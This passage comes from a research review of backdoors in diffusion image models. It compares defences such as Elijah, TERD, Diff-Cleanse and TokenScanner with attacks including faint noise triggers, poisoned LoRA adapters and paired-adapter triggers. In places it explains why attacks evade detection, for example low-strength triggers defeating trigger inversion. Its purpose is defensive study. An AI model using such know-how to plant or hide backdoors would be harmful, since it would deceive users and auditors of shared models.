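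8. A Gaussian blur smooths the result.

Step 4 doesn't quite work as written, because cosine similarity needs two vectors with the same number of entries. The activation map has one number per position, but a Stable Diffusion latent has four. Jha and colleagues say the map also keeps the trigger's latent values, so they probably compare the new latent with h_t itself.

Step 6 barely softens the mask edges, because the masks contain only zeros and ones, which the sigmoid with β = 10 turns into 0.007 and 0.993. Any smooth transition has to come from the final blur.

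The blend in step 7 uses the formula

h_final = h_p·(1 − m_p)·(1 − m_s) + α·h_c·m_p + 0.5α·h_c·m_s

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1 and the masks at exactly 0 or 1, it gives these results:

| Part of the picture | m_p | m_s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1 | 1 | 1.5 × clean latent |
| Area around the patch | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × clean latent |
| Everywhere else | 0 | 0 | Poisoned latent, unchanged |

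A correct replacement would give the clean latent a weight of 1 in the first two rows. Setting α to 2/3 corrects the patch but leaves the surrounding area at a third of its correct value, while setting it to 2 corrects the surrounding area but triples the patch. The formula completely removes the poisoned latent from the surrounding area, although Jha and colleagues describe that area as a gentle mix of clean and poisoned latents. They don't give values for α, β, the two thresholds or the blur widths, or say at which denoising steps the blend happens. If it happens early, later steps might repair some of the damage.

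SAU still performed well in tests. Jha and colleagues tested it on the same kind of corner-patch backdoor as ESD and SKD-CAG. SAU removed the patch from all of the more than 100 test pictures, while ESD removed it from 20%. Image quality, measured by CLIP-IQA, rose from 0.6496 for the poisoned model to 0.7023 after SAU. Given such high quality, the code they ran may well differ from the printed formula.

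### Does SAU erase the backdoor?

None of SAU's eight steps changes the model's weights, although its name includes "unlearning". Jha and colleagues' introduction describes adjusting attention weights, but their method works entirely on latents and doesn't use the model's attention maps. SAU therefore corrects each picture as the model produces it, and the checkpoint keeps its backdoor. SKD-CAG removed the same kind of patch from 98–100% of pictures by changing the weights, so every copy of the repaired checkpoint includes the fix.

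Jha and colleagues don't explain where the clean latent for a new picture comes from. It could come from running the same prompt from the same starting noise with the trigger deleted, but that run already produces the clean picture, so the maps, masks and blending would be unnecessary. Deleting the trigger from every prompt would take one run instead of two. Using the average clean latent μ_c from step 2 instead would paste the same vague texture into the corner of every picture.

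If the clean latent does come from a second run, the 100% figure is weak evidence of erasure. It mostly shows that the masks cover the top left corner, where this backdoor's patch always appears. A fixed square over that corner would probably work as well.

The first step requires knowing the trigger. But a defender who has found one trigger might be able to save the difference h_t and use it to scan other pictures for the same patch, including pictures produced by a second, unknown trigger. Jha and colleagues didn't test this.

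### Local and image-wide effects

SAU did less well against a backdoor that turned pictures black and white. Jha and colleagues show sample pictures for four prompts, describe the result as partial mitigation and give no removal rate. They explain that the style affects the whole picture, so no region stands out for the masks to select. If the similarity is about the same everywhere, a threshold will select nearly the whole picture or almost none of it. If it selects nearly everything, the result is the clean picture multiplied by a constant. If it selects almost nothing, the picture stays black and white. SKD-CAG, which doesn't need to find a region, restored colour in up to 93% of pictures.

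Averaging the latents in step 2 also assumes that the effect stays in one place. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) built backdoors into a model that generates pictures from class labels instead of prompts. These backdoors add a small mark whose position is either fixed or varies among four or nine places. With nine equally likely places, the average difference at each would be about a ninth of the mark's full effect, which a threshold could easily miss. An object swap would be even harder to detect, because a dog that becomes a cat can be any size and anywhere in the picture. The SAU experiments include neither varying positions nor object swaps.

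### Finding a trigger in the starting noise

Removing a backdoor triggered by a pattern in the noise usually starts with trigger inversion, which means searching for a pattern that makes the model behave as if the backdoor were active. The tests below cover BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and a noise-trigger form of VillanDiffusion. Most of the tests use models that generate pictures without a prompt, often trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes.

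The first method to both detect and remove these backdoors was Elijah, which An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, based on a trace that the attack leaves in the denoiser. In BadDiffusion, the attacker's training process adds a little of the trigger at each noising step, so the denoiser learns to take a little away at each denoising step. The noise it predicts therefore contains a faint copy of the trigger. Elijah searches for a pattern τ that minimises

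‖average of M(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖

where M is the denoiser, ε is random noise, T is the first denoising step and λ is the strength of the copy, which An and colleagues set to 0.5. If the real trigger raises a pixel by 1, the denoiser's prediction for that pixel should be about 0.5 higher on average, and the two terms cancel when τ is 1.

Elijah then generates a batch of pictures from noise containing the pattern. If the pictures are nearly identical and look like real images instead of static, it classifies the model as backdoored. Its accuracy was close to 100% on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models.

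The repair uses a frozen copy of the poisoned model, M_f, as a teacher. SKD-CAG later used the same idea for trigger words. Elijah's first two losses are

L₁ = ‖M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖

L₂ = ‖M(ε) − M_f(ε)‖

L₁ trains the model to respond to triggered noise as it used to respond to ordinary noise. L₂ keeps its response to ordinary noise from drifting. With these two losses, the attacker's trigger stopped working after 20 updates, but when An and colleagues ran the search again, they found another pattern that still produced the target. Longer training risked spoiling ordinary pictures, so they added the usual diffusion loss on clean images. For this loss, images generated by the poisoned model worked about as well as real ones, so the defender needs no outside data.

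The complete repair reduced the attack success rate by 99% on average and raised the FID by 3%. The effect on picture quality varied across groups of models, with FID changes ranging from −31% to +17%. In a separate test, the attack still worked nearly every time after fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean training data without the first two losses.

### Better reconstructions

Elijah's value of 0.5 for λ was an educated guess, and it used only the first denoising step. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, worked out how strongly the trigger should appear at every step of a BadDiffusion model:

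λₜ = (1 − √αₜ)·√(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

Here αₜ sets how much of the picture noising step t keeps, and ᾱₜ is the product of these values up to that step. In the experiments, αₜ was 0.98 at the noisiest step and ᾱₜ was almost zero, which gives λ = 0.50, so the guess was right for this attack at that step. λ falls to about 0.35 later in denoising, when ᾱₜ has risen to 0.5.

The formula doesn't contain the trigger, so the strengths should be the same for any trigger. A defender can plant a known trigger in a copy of the suspicious model, measure the strength λₜ at each denoising step, and use those values to search for the attacker's trigger. PureDiffusion did this over the first ten steps.

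For a trigger in the shape of an 18-pixel stop sign, Elijah's reconstruction never produced the target. PureDiffusion's produced it in 68.75% of trials, close to the 75% for the real trigger. All the published rates are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 pictures per test, so small differences mean little. For one warning-sign trigger, the reconstruction worked every time, while the real trigger worked only 62.5% of the time.

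That last result is a problem for a defence, because an attacker can use the same search to improve a trigger. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, present the search as a tool for both defence and attack. They extended it to fifty steps and also covered TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. In both versions, the defence only detects backdoors, so the defender needs another method to repair the weights.

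TERD, from Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, avoids having to know λ. Mo and colleagues argue that no single value suits every attack, because TrojDiff trains the denoiser to predict only the ordinary noise, leaving no copy of the trigger in its output. (Truong and Le nevertheless derive a non-zero value for TrojDiff.) TERD adds the same candidate trigger r to two random noises, ε₁ and ε₂, and measures the denoiser's error on each:

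‖(F(x₁) − ε₁) − (F(x₂) − ε₂)‖ − κ‖r‖

F is the denoiser, and x₁ and x₂ are the two noisy inputs with the trigger added. Any copy of the trigger appears in both errors, so the subtraction cancels it. The last term, with weight κ, rewards larger patterns, because otherwise the search could return an empty one.

TERD searches for the trigger in two stages. The target is unknown at first, so TERD substitutes random noise for it and estimates a rough trigger. This substitution is reasonable at the noisiest steps because hardly any of the picture is left. TERD then generates a picture with the rough trigger, treats that picture as the target and refines the trigger.

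TERD classifies a model by measuring how far the recovered trigger shifts the noise from its normal distribution. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is r²/2 for a pixel shifted by r with its spread unchanged. The average divergence over all pixels reveals a trigger that covers the whole image, and the variance across pixels reveals a small patch. TERD can also screen incoming noise by checking whether it fits the ordinary or the triggered distribution better.

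In Mo and colleagues' tests, TERD made no errors when checking models or noise for any of the three attacks. The search took 11 to 25 minutes, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model. TERD doesn't repair the weights, so it protects the model only while someone keeps checking the noise.

### Pruning the channels that respond to the trigger

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the finished pictures, instead of the predicted noise, to search for a pattern that makes the model's pictures resemble one another. Clean models also have such patterns, but these tend to produce a plain colour or static. A second loss therefore penalises pictures whose entropy, a measure of how varied their pixels are, is extremely low or high. Detection accuracy was between 51% and 75% without this loss, depending on the attack, and at least 97% with it.

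The repair removes whole channels from the denoiser, a channel being one of the feature maps that a layer computes. To estimate how much a weight θ matters, Diff-Cleanse multiplies it by the gradient of the loss L:

importance = |θ · ∂L/∂θ|

Diff-Cleanse scores each weight by estimating how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. It adds up the scores for each channel, once with clean inputs and once with triggered ones, and removes the channels where the two totals differ most. It then fine-tunes the pruned model, using the unpruned model's responses to clean inputs as a guide.

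Removing 1% to 2% of the channels cut the attack success rate by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the attack and model. Jiang and colleagues regard the backdoor as fully removed even where the drop was 78 points, which makes sense if that attack originally succeeded only about 78% of the time. The FID rose by about three to four points. Ordinary pruning, which removes the channels that matter least for clean pictures, had to remove 7% to 13% of the channels and raised the FID by four to eight and a half points. Removing individual weights instead of whole channels was less reliable, because the backdoor tended to return after fine-tuning.

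The repair also worked when the reconstructed trigger didn't activate the backdoor well. This is useful because a defender can't easily tell how good a reconstruction is. The reconstruction only has to activate roughly the same channels as the real trigger.

An and colleagues, who developed Elijah, reported that it detected VillanDiffusion backdoors with 100% accuracy in latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. Jiang and colleagues tested it on the same type of model and backdoor and measured an accuracy of 50%, compared with 100% for Diff-Cleanse.

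### Faint triggers defeat the search

In *TooBad*, published in June 2026, Truong and Le optimise their faint trigger so that it already pushes a clean model towards the target, so the model has less to learn from the poisoned data. The attack succeeded 68% of the time with 0.2% of the training data poisoned, and 93% of the time with 1%. VillanDiffusion with a stop-sign trigger never succeeded at 1% and reached 38% at 5%. Mo and colleagues tested TERD at poisoning rates down to 2% because they believed attacks failed below that, which is no longer true.

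Truong and Le then ran three defences, including their own, on the poisoned models. They also tested two weakened versions of TooBad, as well as UIBDiffusion, an earlier attack with a faint trigger. The table gives detection accuracy.

| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 32.2% | 90.8% | 100% |
| UIBDiffusion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TooBad, no limit on strength | 27.7% | 85.3% | 100% |
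| TooBad, no limit on area | 13.1% | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| TooBad | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trigger evades the defences mostly because its strength is limited. None of its values can exceed 0.15, while the ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. On TERD's measure, a pixel shifted by 0.15 scores about 0.011, compared with 0.5 for a shift of 1. Elijah would have to detect an average change of about 0.075 in the predicted noise, which random variation can easily hide.

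The failure happens in the search for the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed triggers were at a distance of 40 to 41 from the real one. The real trigger has 3,072 values, at most a fifth of them non-zero and none above 0.15, so its length is no more than 3.7. If both figures are on the same scale, a guess of all zeros would have been much closer than any of the reconstructions. If the defender had the exact trigger, TERD's check on incoming noise could still be correct up to about 97% of the time, by the same arithmetic.

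Earlier researchers had considered attackers who try to evade defences. An and colleagues added Elijah's repair loss to an attack, which then failed to implant the backdoor. Mo and colleagues made existing triggers fainter, which weakened TERD's detection but visibly degraded ordinary pictures. *TooBad*, by Truong and Le, avoids this trade-off by choosing a different pattern instead of dimming an old one, and its models produced better ordinary pictures than models backdoored by the other attacks.

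The experiments test only detection, so they don't show whether Elijah could repair such a model if the defender suspected a backdoor anyway. They also leave out Diff-Cleanse, which might do better. TooBad still produces one fixed picture, which is the kind of repetition Diff-Cleanse checks for, and Diff-Cleanse's pruning can work even with a poorly reconstructed pattern. But the pattern would still have to be good enough to make the pictures repeat.

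Aiken and colleagues doubt that attacks that require control of the starting noise are a realistic threat, and their own attack doesn't require it. Their attack works because ordinary noise sometimes resembles the trigger by chance, and it affects only one class of picture. In one CIFAR-10 model, 28.5% of the pictures in the chosen class contained the attacker's mark when generated from ordinary noise, and none did in the other classes tested. Checking incoming noise, as TERD does, helps little when nobody has tampered with it. Aiken and colleagues point out that Diff-Cleanse relies on backdoored pictures looking alike, whereas their mark can appear in many different pictures.

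### Why these methods don't work on trigger words

The search methods work because a noise trigger is an array of numbers, so the defender can start with a random array and improve it by small adjustments. Trigger words can't be found this way because they come from a fixed vocabulary, and a word such as "latte" can't be adjusted slightly.

The trace that Elijah and PureDiffusion look for is also missing, because a denoiser trained on a trigger word never learns to subtract a pattern from the noise. Elijah's repair loss doesn't remove the backdoor either, because it trains the model to respond normally to the noise, which the poisoned model already does when the word isn't in the prompt.

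Mo and colleagues exclude text triggers because, they argue, a defender can easily deal with them by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the training data. Neither would help someone who has downloaded a checkpoint with a BadT2I backdoor. Truong and Le limit their claims to attacks on the denoiser through its noise. They add that defences that examine the text side, such as T2IShield, miss noise triggers. A defender who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect would need to run both kinds of check.

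The repair stage is easier to adapt once the defender knows the trigger word, as SKD-CAG shows. Diff-Cleanse's pruning could also be adapted by scoring each channel on prompts with and without the trigger, then removing the channels that respond mainly to it. Diff-Cleanse tested only models that take no prompt, however. In a text-to-image model, pruning the channels for a trigger such as "coffee" might also damage ordinary pictures of coffee.

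## How do backdoors arrive through personalisation, and can they be erased?

To personalise an image model, for example to draw one particular dog, a user supplies a few pictures and a word for them. An attacker can plant a backdoor the same way by supplying pictures that don't match the word. How easily a defender can remove the backdoor depends largely on where the personalisation method stores what it learns, which may be in an extra word in the vocabulary, in the denoiser, or in a separate file.

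### What each method changes

Textual inversion adds an entry to the text encoder's vocabulary and learns a vector for it. Training uses captions such as "a photo of [V]" and adjusts only the vector for "[V]" until the frozen denoiser predicts the noise in the pictures of the dog well. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the vector is 768 numbers, or about three kilobytes, and a user loads it alongside an existing checkpoint.

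DreamBooth fine-tunes the denoiser until a rare string produces the dog, without adding anything to the vocabulary. The string can also be "[V]", but the text encoder reads it as three existing characters, "[", "V" and "]", whose vectors don't change. Training can alter any of the denoiser's 860 million weights, so it usually produces a new checkpoint of a few gigabytes.

LoRA is a compact way to store a weight change. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, training leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns. The adapted model uses

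W′ = W + αBA

where the user sets the strength α, usually between 0 and 1. If W is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers, while B and A at r = 4 hold 6,144 between them, about 1% as many. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, a different team from the one behind TrojDiff, give typical file sizes of 2 to 200 megabytes. A user can also merge an adapter, which means adding αBA to W and saving the sum as a new checkpoint. After that there is no separate file to inspect.

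Adapter-sharing sites list "trigger words" that make an adapter generate its advertised subject. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) calls these "activation words", which avoids confusing them with a backdoor's trigger.

### A phrase taught with the wrong pictures

Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker can turn personalisation into an attack just by training a phrase on pictures of something else. In one example, they taught a model the phrase "beautiful car" with a few pictures of a Chow Chow, and the prompt "a photo of a beautiful car on a road" then produced the dog. They assumed that the attacker controls the training and publishes the resulting model, but doesn't know what the victim will type. Each backdoor took four to six pictures. *BackdoorDM* later timed both versions of the attack at about 40 minutes.

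Huang and colleagues compared textual inversion with DreamBooth, using "[V] car" and "[V] fridge" as triggers and five kinds of object as targets. CLIP classified 100 pictures for each test. The first row below covers the ten combinations of trigger and target. The other two rows cover prompts without a trigger for seven kinds of object, averaged over the ten poisoned models.

| | Clean model | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
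|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | – | 99–100% | 44–100% |
| Ordinary objects recognised | 94–100% | 99–100% | 6–43% |
| FID of those pictures | 6–18 | 6–17 | 67–95 |

They give an overall success rate of 99.3% for textual inversion. The ten DreamBooth rates average 86.6%.

The difference comes from where each method stores the backdoor. Textual inversion stores it in a single vector for the added word, so the model behaves as before on prompts without that word. DreamBooth has to make the denoiser treat "[V] car" as a dog and "car" as a car using the same weights. When the DreamBooth trigger was "beautiful car", pictures for "beautiful" and for "car" changed too.

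The DreamBooth versions drew a recognisable backpack only 9% of the time on average, so users would soon notice a problem. *BackdoorDM* found milder damage when it repeated the attack with "[V] dog" as the trigger and a cat as the target. Judged by GPT-4o, accuracy on clean prompts was 84.3% for textual inversion and 70.9% for DreamBooth. The attacks also succeeded less often, with rates of 88.7% and 51.3% respectively. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the DreamBooth attack's success rate was only 4.4%.

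*BackdoorDM* found that the textual-inversion backdoor preserved 30% of the rest of a triggered prompt, compared with 85% for EvilEdit. This makes the backdoor easier to notice once it is triggered, because someone who asks for a dog on a beach may well lose the beach along with the dog.

### Deleting an added word

Huang and colleagues considered what a defence would involve but did not build one. A defender who can only send prompts to the model has no hint of what the trigger is and can't try every phrase. With access to the weights, the defender can search the vocabulary, because a textual-inversion trigger must have an entry there. They thought this would be difficult too, since the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, the defender doesn't know which are new, and an added entry such as "beautiful car" looks ordinary.

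The search is much easier than they suggest, because CLIP's original vocabulary is public and a program can list every entry that a downloaded model has added to it. Comparing the vectors as well would reveal any existing entry that an attacker had overwritten. If the model's maker had added hundreds of words for legitimate reasons, the defender would have to test those too, but would still avoid testing the whole vocabulary.

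Deleting the entry should remove the backdoor completely. Textual inversion changed nothing else, so the text encoder would again process "beautiful car" as two ordinary words, and the model should draw a car, which is a better outcome than mapping the trigger to an empty prompt. This is an inference from how the method works, since neither Huang and colleagues nor *BackdoorDM* tested deletion.

*BackdoorDM* tested two other defences on this backdoor. T2IShield's edit reduced both the attack success rate and accuracy on clean prompts to zero. The same happened with all five attacks in the comparison, including Rickrolling, where T2IShield's developers had recovered pictures close to the benign ones. The edit evidently broke the model in these runs, so the zero attack success rates are not evidence of successful erasure. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms left textual inversion with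 a 40% success rate. Chew and colleagues had reported zero, but they combined synonyms with several other alterations.

### Adapters that do what they advertise

Most model sharing now involves adapters. Liu and Zhang cite a June 2026 Hugging Face analysis in which more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints were LoRA-based.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, consider an attacker who uploads an attractive adapter to a site such as Civitai. The adapter produces the advertised object or style, but adding a common adjective to its activation word triggers the backdoor. For example, "car" produces a car, while "cool car" produces a cat. The victim's base model stays clean, and the attacker needs only public weights and a small set of pictures.

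Simply training an adapter on a mixture of correct and mismatched pictures produced an attack that succeeded only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. Lyu and colleagues explain that "car" and "cool car" have similar vectors, so it is hard to train a small adapter to respond to them in completely different ways. Their attack, MasqLoRA, changes the text encoder as well as the denoiser to bring the trigger's vector close to the target's. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over three targets with 5,000 triggered pictures each. On clean prompts, its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was 31.4 on v1.5, compared with 32.4 for a harmless adapter.

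MasqLoRA was less reliable when disguised as an art style and used to produce violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing pictures. Its success rates ranged from 75% to 88% across six styles and six kinds of content. Loading four poisoned adapters together lowered the success rate from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. It also made the pictures follow clean prompts less closely.

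Lyu and colleagues tested no removal method, but they explored detecting the backdoor by comparing the similarity of "car" and "cool car" in the base model with their similarity once the adapter is loaded. A harmless adapter shifts this similarity slightly, while the poisoned one made it drop sharply in both the text encoder and the denoiser. They show this for one trigger and give no detection rate. An auditor would also have to guess which adjectives to try.

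The sites' checks offer little protection. Chen and colleagues made poisoned adapters that inserted a brand logo or a phishing message into pictures, and uploaded them privately to Civitai and Liblib. Both sites accepted the files and ran them. They report that the sites moderate preview images and look for reposted files, but don't examine the weights.

They also tried PEFTGuard, a detector trained on the weights of known clean and poisoned adapters. In its best configurations, it caught all 50 poisoned adapters in the test but also flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones. When the poisoned adapters had targets absent from its training, it flagged at least 22 of the 50 clean ones.

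### Scanning an adapter for its trigger

Liu and Zhang's scanner needs neither a triggered prompt nor examples of poisoned adapters. It relies on a trace that training leaves in the adapter. Every training example containing the trigger pushes the weights in a direction set by the trigger's vector h. If the trigger appears often enough, these pushes add up to roughly

ΔW ≈ g·hᵀ

where ΔW is the adapter's change to one matrix and g is a column of numbers that depends on the training errors. For any other word with vector x, the adapter's effect is then about g·(h·x), so it is large only when x points in nearly the same direction as h.

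Suppose h = (1, 0) and g has length 2. The trigger gets a response of 2. A related word with vector (0.8, 0.6) gets 1.6, and an unrelated word with vector (0.1, 0.99) gets 0.2.

TokenScanner measures this response for every token in CLIP's vocabulary, placing each one in four simple sentences such as "a photo of {token}". In each cross-attention layer, it multiplies the size of the change to the keys by the size of the change to the values, then takes the median. If the adapter also alters the text encoder, the scanner measures how far each token's vector moves. To judge the denoiser part, it divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the twenty highest. A high ratio means a few tokens stand out, and the scanner flags an adapter that scores above about 90% of harmless reference adapters.

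It caught 96.6% of 840 poisoned adapters for Stable Diffusion v1.5, including every MasqLoRA adapter, and wrongly flagged 11.0% of 840 popular public ones. Part of the trigger was among its top five candidates 99.4% of the time. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, excluding setup, because it generates no pictures. NaviT2I would need about 17 hours to try the same vocabulary.

If one adapter in a thousand were poisoned, a sharing site would get over 100 false alarms for each backdoor it caught. It could then test the top five candidates per adapter by generating pictures with them, which is manageable.

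Like Chew and colleagues, Liu and Zhang found that words with vectors similar to the trigger's can also activate the backdoor. Most of the similar words they tested did, as did most fragments of a trigger. In their example, a trigger of "fashion" can raise the score of "fashionable".

### Dropping or editing an adapter

When the adapter is still a separate file, the user can remove the backdoor by no longer loading the adapter. The base weights W never changed, so this restores the original model exactly, including the trigger's normal meaning. However, the user also loses the subject or style they downloaded the adapter for.

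A user who wants to keep the adapter could lower α instead. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate in three of four scenarios was near zero at α = 0.5 and above 90% at α = 1. However, lowering α also weakens the advertised style, and an attacker can compensate by publishing an adapter with larger weights.

The scanner's arithmetic suggests a more precise edit. If h is the trigger's vector, scaled to length one, the defender could replace BA with

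BA·(I − hhᵀ)

which makes the adapter's response to h exactly zero. The untouched base model would then supply the trigger's normal meaning.

But this edit also weakens the adapter's response to related words. With h = (1, 0), an activation word at (0.8, 0.6) would affect the adapter only through its second number, 0.6. MasqLoRA deliberately uses a trigger close to the activation word, so the edit might damage the feature the user wants to keep. The edit would also have to cover the trigger's neighbours, and the text encoder would need a separate repair. None of these adapter studies tested such an edit on an image model.

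In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a repair designed for adapters, which realigns the adapter's directions layer by layer without changing the base model. They report that it worked against five backdoor attacks on three models and preserved ordinary performance, and that each patch took less than 20 seconds to build. It is not yet known whether the repair would work on an image adapter such as MasqLoRA's.

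### After an adapter has been merged

Merging makes removal harder because the adapter's changes become part of the checkpoint. A defender who has the original adapter file and knows the strength used can subtract αBA and recover W, apart from rounding. If several people have merged adapters in turn, the defender may have only the base model and the final weights. The difference between them is the sum of everyone's changes, and the defender can't tell from it which changes came from which adapter. Subtracting the whole difference restores the base model but also removes the legitimate changes.

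Further merging doesn't reliably dilute a backdoor either. Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with a series of harmless ones, and both the logo and the phishing backdoor still worked every time after the fifth merge. In a separate test, when they gave a harmless adapter 1.5 times the weight of the poisoned one, the phishing trigger alone worked 29.4% of the time. The rate was 72.8% when the prompt also contained both adapters' activation words, as a normal user's prompt would.

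The difference between a checkpoint and its base model is still useful for detection. Liu and Zhang adapted their scanner to check individual prompts on full checkpoints by treating that difference as if it were an adapter. On a backdoor planted with Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack, the scanner caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the ordinary ones. The method requires knowing which base model the checkpoint came from.

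Removal then means erasing the trigger from the denoiser. In the closest test, reported in *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated a DreamBooth backdoor that UCE had barely weakened. A merged adapter also changes the denoiser's weights, so their repair might work there too, but they didn't test one.

MasqLoRA would be harder to repair because it also alters the text encoder. When the prompt contains "cool car", the denoiser receives a vector close to the one for "cat". A repair that trains only the denoiser would have to teach it to draw a car from that vector, which could spoil ordinary pictures of cats. Restoring a clean text encoder before repairing the denoiser seems safer, though this too is untested.

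### When the trigger is another adapter

*LoRango* (2026) describes an attack that splits the backdoor between two adapters. The attacker publishes both as useful files, and a user who loads them together gets a result that neither the prompt nor the adapters' descriptions mention. The prompt contains no trigger because the second adapter's presence activates the first.

This is possible even though loading two adapters just adds their weight changes together. A neural network's output isn't a simple sum of its inputs. Imagine a neuron that outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If each adapter raises the input from 0 to 0.8, neither has any effect alone. Together they raise it to 1.6, and the neuron outputs 0.6. *LoRango* expresses the effect of the combination as

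I = y(S + P) − y(S) − y(P) + y(∅)

where S and P are the two adapters, y is the output and ∅ means that neither is loaded. In the example, I = 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6. If the adapters' effects simply added up, I would be zero.

Matched pairs of adapters produced the attacker's target 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL, while single adapters did so between 2.8% and 4.6% of the time. The targets included a different object, style or material, and a disrupted scene. In a test with four pairs, mixing adapters from different pairs set off the backdoor in 6 of 1,200 cases. The attack still worked at least 87% of the time when four unrelated adapters were also loaded. In small tests with 20 images each, it worked 95% of the time on SD3 and 80% on FLUX, two models with transformer denoisers. The paper does not test any defences.

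Checking one adapter at a time misses this attack because each adapter on its own produces pictures almost identical to those of its harmless version. An inspector who generated 100 pictures might see the target three or four times, but would have to recognise it as more than an odd result. TokenScanner would probably miss the attack too, because it looks for a word that provokes an unusual response in cross-attention, and LoRango uses no such word and makes its changes in other layers.

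A sharing site can't check every combination. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai in one month, which would make about 377 billion pairs. A user with five adapters has only ten pairs, so it makes more sense to test the set someone plans to load. The user could generate an image with any ordinary prompt, because the backdoor needs no special words. They could then repeat the prompt with the same starting noise, leaving out each adapter in turn, and look for changes that the missing adapter's description doesn't explain. Harmless adapters also interact, so some of these changes would be false alarms.

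If the user finds the pair of adapters, unloading either one should be enough, since the attack's success rate falls from about 98% to below 5% when only one is loaded. Unloading both removes the backdoor entirely.

Merging both adapters into a checkpoint would activate the hidden behaviour for every prompt. SKD-CAG would then have no teacher, because it uses the model's correct response to an untriggered prompt. A clean reference model could serve as the teacher instead, provided the defender knew what the checkpoint was supposed to add to it. If only one adapter were merged, the checkpoint would look normal until a user loaded the other. Unloading that adapter would restore normal pictures but leave half of the backdoor in the checkpoint.

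## Does erasure hold when the model is later fine-tuned or personalised?

People who download a repaired checkpoint often fine-tune it on their own pictures, personalise it or merge it with another model, and any of these can alter the weights that the repair changed. Researchers have studied the effect mostly on erased concepts, such as celebrities and nudity, and found that many of these come back.

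### Concepts that return after unrelated training

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1, then fine-tuned the models on pictures from the same domain that didn't show those concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities, as a developer might to improve the faces a model generates.

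They tested ESD, UCE and five other erasure methods. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and EraseDiff does something similar through a two-level optimisation. MACE combines a closed-form edit with LoRA training. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most to the concept and train those. The table shows how often v1.4 produced the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

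| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
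| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects but barely changed UCE's. UCE's score on unsafe content also stayed steady, but this is weak evidence that the erasure lasts, because the model still produced such content about two-thirds of the time after UCE's erasure and before any fine-tuning.

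When Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned a UCE-edited model with LoRA, the erased concepts did not return. They suspect that UCE lasts because it maps a name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person", and changes only cross-attention. This durability is less useful for removing backdoors, because UCE often stopped the attacker's target from appearing but did not restore the image the user had asked for.

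Very little training can bring an erased concept back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 pictures were enough. The erased concept can also appear when the prompt asks for something else. In one case, a model from which cars had been erased drew one after fine-tuning when the prompt asked for an aeroplane. ESD, SDD, MACE and even UCE had this problem in at least one of the object tests, and a check that only uses the erased concept's name would miss it.

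Suriyakumar and colleagues use a simplified linear model to explain why erased concepts return. If the erased concept corresponds to the direction (1, 0) in the weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated pictures moves the weights along (0.6, 0.8), each unit of movement restores 0.6 of a unit in the erased direction. Directions in which the training pictures vary little are especially vulnerable, because the data barely constrains the weights there.

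They conclude that any overlap between the two sets of directions is enough for some return. Their formula is weaker than that. It gives a minimum size for the push into the erased directions:

push ≥ 2·√(1 − ᾱₜ)·√s

Here s is the smallest squared overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the erased directions. If even one fine-tuning direction has no overlap with the erased directions, s is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee that the concept will return, though it still might.

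The same thing can happen when a company keeps the weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards there, often without the customer knowing.

### Bringing a concept back on purpose

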